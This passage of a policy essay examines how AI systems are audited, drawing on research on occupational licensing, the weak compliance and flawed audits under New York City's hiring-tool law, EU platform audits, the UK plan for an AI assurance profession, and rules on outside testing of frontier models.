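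The argument assumes that the state can recognise poor quality. A licensing examination that mostly tested memory would make AI audits more expensive without making them better.

*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) found that 29% of American workers needed a licence. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than comparable workers, while government certification made much less difference to pay. Licensed workers may be better in ways the survey missed, but licensing probably explains some of the gap by keeping competitors out.

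Two studies of health care found higher prices under stricter rules, but no sign of the better work that might make patients accept them. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser licensing of dentists. The stricter states had higher prices, but their recruits' teeth were no better. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and others, 2016) found that stricter state limits on the work of nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by 3–16% and had no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

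Licensing has sometimes worked well. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) found that maternal deaths fell by roughly 7% when American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Midwives could learn hygiene practices that doctors already knew prevented infection. The studies of dentists and nurse practitioners compared stricter with looser rules in trades that already had trained staff, so they are weak evidence about a field with no entry requirements. The midwives are a closer comparison, but AI auditing has few practices as well proven as those hygiene practices were.

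Kleiner generally favours certification because customers can still choose a cheaper uncertified provider. That works when the customer suffers the consequences of a bad choice, but when an employer hires a careless bias auditor, most of the risk falls on job applicants. The case for restricting who may audit hiring tools is therefore stronger than the case for restricting who may cut hair, provided someone can first establish what a competent bias auditor does.

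### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a bias audit, which it defines as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The city's rules add conditions on the auditor's independence but none on skill. Before the rules took effect in July 2023, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a field scan of the industry, had recommended formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation. A member of the public who commented on the draft rules, on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, also thought the city should regulate auditors.

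The law's duties fall on the employer, not the software vendor, and include telling candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law only covers a tool that "substantially assists" a decision or replaces human discretion. The rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software slightly differently, and only one will need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether it needs one.

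The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Because the city's law sets no pass mark, an employer could publish such a figure and keep using the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how the law was working a few months after it took effect. They trained 155 Cornell students to look for audits the way a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. The students covered 391 employers, chosen mainly from those that had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

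The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which is a legal way to avoid the audit.

Some of the other 373 employers may have ignored the law, but others may not have used a hiring tool or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell which, so a missing audit report is no evidence of a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," and it means researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

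The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would score below that. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had reason not to post, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency sue them, while the city was unlikely to notice a missing report.

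### The auditors' experience

In the second half of 2023, Lara Groves and other colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law for that companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). The interviewees did four different jobs under the name of auditing: preparing companies for an audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that someone else had audited properly. Some did more than one. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice. They also found preparing clients for other laws more lucrative than bias audits. Some employers had their own staff do the audit because they considered another department independent enough.

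The interviewees based their legitimacy on whatever expertise they already had, including software engineering, statistics and occupational psychology. Abbott would expect this when a new task appears and no occupation has a settled claim to it.

The law gave auditors little help in getting the data. The auditor worked for the employer, but the vendor usually held the records and had no duty to hand them over. One auditor described having to be "aggressive" with vendors. Another had a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee admitted that it would be very easy to pick rows of data that gave "stellar results".

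*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection of published audits, 44 reports containing 116 audits, which took hundreds of hours to find. Eleven auditors wrote the reports, and three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) wrote more than half of them. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published one.

Some of the audits were very poor. At least one used scores from a random number generator in place of real applicants' scores, which can't reveal anything about the tool. Under the rules, the impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. If auditors can't apply a simple formula consistently, they will probably do worse with questions that need more judgement.

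Missing data was a bigger problem. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left some people out for this reason. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so that the women's impact ratio is 0.8, and another 50 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be:

40 / (100 + 50) ≈ 27%

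The ratio would then be about 0.53, or 1.2 if the tool had selected all 50. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%, which is still far too high for an employer to claim that an audit has shown its tool to be unbiased.

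### Who checks the audits

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, explained part of the reason. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department had found one problem when it looked at the postings of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

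The department didn't use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office. A regulator that can't recognise a bad audit has the same problem as an ordinary client, but its mistakes affect everyone. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

The department may now have the means to do this. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should persuade more employers to publish audits, but it won't improve the audits unless the department also examines their quality.

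### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, is stricter. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor needs proven expertise in risk management and technical competence. It can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and it can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

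The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. A platform that gets comments or a negative opinion has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. Platforms have to publish the report, though they may remove confidential information. The European Commission decides which platforms the EU law covers, so it is clear which ones must be audited, whereas employers in New York can decide that their law doesn't apply to them.

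Accounting firms won much of the work in the first round of audits under the EU law, in 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's platforms, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, a large advisory firm. Wikipedia, which counts as a very large platform, hired Holistic AI, one of the three specialists that had written most of the New York reports. *Auditing Work* reports that the big firms that sold audits under the EU law had stayed out of the New York market.

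The wording of the two laws probably explains much of the difference. New York requires a table of ratios, which a small firm of statisticians can produce. The EU requires an opinion on dozens of legal duties, from handling complaints to assessing risks to elections, and its detailed rules call for "reasonable assurance", a term from accountancy. Only a large organisation can easily staff such an audit. Lawmakers can therefore unintentionally settle Abbott's contest over jurisdiction by how they describe the task.

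In addition to these audits, the European Commission can run its own investigation of a platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after a two-year investigation. A platform that receives a clean audit opinion can therefore still face a second examination by someone it didn't choose. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, though the Commission chooses its targets and investigates far fewer.

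### The British plan for a profession

In its roadmap of September 2025, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance:

- It could support a profession, by certifying or registering individuals who have the right skills.
- It could certify processes, so that a firm might hold a quality mark for its method of doing bias audits.
- It could support the accreditation of firms that show they are competent to provide assurance.

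It decided to work towards a profession first. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive. Companies seeking security certification for IT products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, typically wait six months to a year. A certified process is also hard to change when methods improve, and according to the roadmap, certification could imply agreement about best practice where none exists. Accreditation would be difficult because firms offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write, and few suitable standards existed. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify AI management systems, had come out only two months before.

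Much of this reasoning also counts against making auditing a profession. Nobody can say exactly what an auditor should know if there is no agreement on the best way to audit a model. The roadmap accepts this and says it would be premature to set up a regulated body now. It proposes preparatory work first and suggests auditing as the first specialism to certify because it is more mature than the rest of the field.

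One advantage of focusing on individuals is that a register could help a good auditor leave a bad firm, because people take their skills and reputations with them. The British consultants' institute also began with individuals, but it never got the Royal Charter that it hoped would restrict who could use their title. AI auditors start with more official support than the consultants had, though they are much less organised.

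The government's main motive is economic. It estimates that AI assurance contributed about £1 billion to the British economy in 2024 and could contribute £18.8 billion by 2035. According to BCS's account of the launch, the trade association techUK expects the sector to grow only sixfold over the next decade, so the government's 2035 estimate should be treated with some caution. A scheme that makes auditors' services easier to sell may help the sector grow without protecting the people whom AI systems affect. Buyers and sellers might both be happy with a qualification that is quick to get.

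The consortium followed in June 2026, with an initial term of one year. Besides BCS, its founding members are the accreditation body UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. BCS lists five workstreams, each with output due in the first year.

| Workstream | Planned output |
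|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework describing what AI assurance professionals need to know |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering |
| Access to information | A statement of what providers need to see for different kinds of work |
| Data standards and links with other countries | Recommendations on which standards to adopt and how to align with the EU and the US |
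| Building the profession | A vision paper and recommendations on certification, registration and growth |

The workstream on access could be the most useful. Auditors in New York struggled to get data from vendors, and a code of ethics wouldn't have helped them. The consortium can only describe what auditors need, though. The government has promised to explore ways to put the guidelines into practice, but hasn't said companies will have to follow them.

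The membership is a reasonable mix, though some members have obvious interests. BSI, for example, sells a service for testing algorithms and datasets, and it is now helping to define who is competent to do such work. techUK runs an advisory group to keep the results "grounded in how industry operates today". That should make the framework practical, but the framework could also end up describing what firms already do, which is how corporate professionalism usually begins. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, is the member best placed to object.

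Nobody has to hire an auditor from the future register, so practitioners may see little reason to join. The government could change this fairly cheaply by requiring registered auditors for the AI systems it buys.

### Outside testing of frontier models

The EU also has the most detailed rules on outside testing of frontier models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how. The code is voluntary, and most leading developers signed it, though Meta refused. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators with expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and good information security.

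Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code suggests advertising for 20 working days before giving up. This is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but a developer that doesn't want one could advertise unattractive terms and report that nobody suitable applied. The developer also decides who is qualified. If a developer keeps failing to find anyone, the Commission can check on it by evaluating the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so.

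For most other AI systems, the EU relies on companies to check themselves. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, as "predominantly self-regulatory".

American states ask frontier developers to disclose any outside testing but don't require them to have it done. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they use outside assessors and how far outsiders took part in evaluating each new model. A developer that used no outside assessors can comply by saying so. New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports, with a new office to oversee them. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required yearly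 outside audits, but the governor vetoed it.

The federal government has given itself a larger role in model releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Also that month, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

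The government licenses the model under this arrangement, which does nothing for the standing of outside evaluators. It is almost the reverse of New York City's law, which produces public reports that nobody has to act on. Federal officials can stop a model's release, but in early November the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the framework, The Information reported. Outsiders can't judge whether the officials are competent without knowing which tests they run or what result would worry them. Developers also can't tell whether a refusal reflects a danger or a political dispute.

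Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to write rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see far more than METR saw in its six days at OpenAI, but they would also work every day alongside the people they were checking, as Arthur Andersen's staff did at Enron.

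David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Leland's theory gives the charge some support, since companies that can already meet a strict standard gain when it keeps others out. Anthropic employs many safety researchers and could comply more easily than a newcomer. But parts of the plan, especially the waiting period, would also burden Anthropic considerably, and a rule that serves a company's interest can still be a good rule. The plan's details would be better evidence of capture than the company's motives. Sacks would have a strong case if Congress let the leading developers write the tests and choose the testers. Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, which is a risk in a voluntary system whose terms the developers negotiate themselves.

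### Mandating audits before auditors are ready

Britain's experience with company accounts suggests that a government can mandate audits long before a profession is ready to do them. Parliament required companies to appoint auditors in 1844, when hardly anyone had trained for the work and an ordinary shareholder could do it. It dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900. By then the chartered accountants had an institute, founded in 1880, that held examinations. The law did not generally require auditors to be qualified until 1948, so compulsory audits gave accountants work for decades before unqualified people lost the right to do it.

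Supporters of early mandates argue that a field can't become competent without clients. Few people will train for years to do audits that nobody buys. One of the New York auditors was fairly forgiving of Local Law 144 for this reason, saying that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better." Another said that the law had made clients document their systems and think about AI more carefully.

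Bad audits are dangerous because they reassure people. An employer with a worthless report can tell applicants that an independent expert has checked its tool, which leaves the applicants worse off than if there were no report.

But most of what went wrong in New York had little to do with the auditors' competence. Better auditors would not have used random numbers or miscalculated the ratios, but they couldn't have stopped employers from exempting themselves or hiding unwelcome results, or made the city answer its phone calls. The city would still have had most of these problems if it had waited ten years for auditing to become a mature profession and then passed the same law.

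A government that wants audits of ordinary AI systems could therefore act now, with a law that relies less on auditors' judgement and requires more of employers, vendors and officials. The law could define its scope by what a tool does, so that employers can't argue that their tools aren't covered, and require vendors to supply the data. Every audit, whatever its result, could go into a public archive under the auditor's name. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such an archive. Officials could then repeat a random sample of the audits and publish how often each auditor made serious mistakes. After a few years, the government would have evidence about which skills and methods matter, and could base an entry requirement for auditors on that evidence rather than on a committee's guess.

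Frontier models need a different approach because so few people can test them well. If a law suddenly required full audits of every developer, much of the work would go to well-staffed firms with little experience of frontier models. Lawmakers could start by giving qualified evaluators a legal right to the access and publication terms they now have to negotiate. In the meantime, government institutes could do the most sensitive testing, especially any that involves secret information about weapons. They would need to publish their methods as far as security allows, since their staff can make mistakes and a developer can't take its model to a different government for a second opinion.
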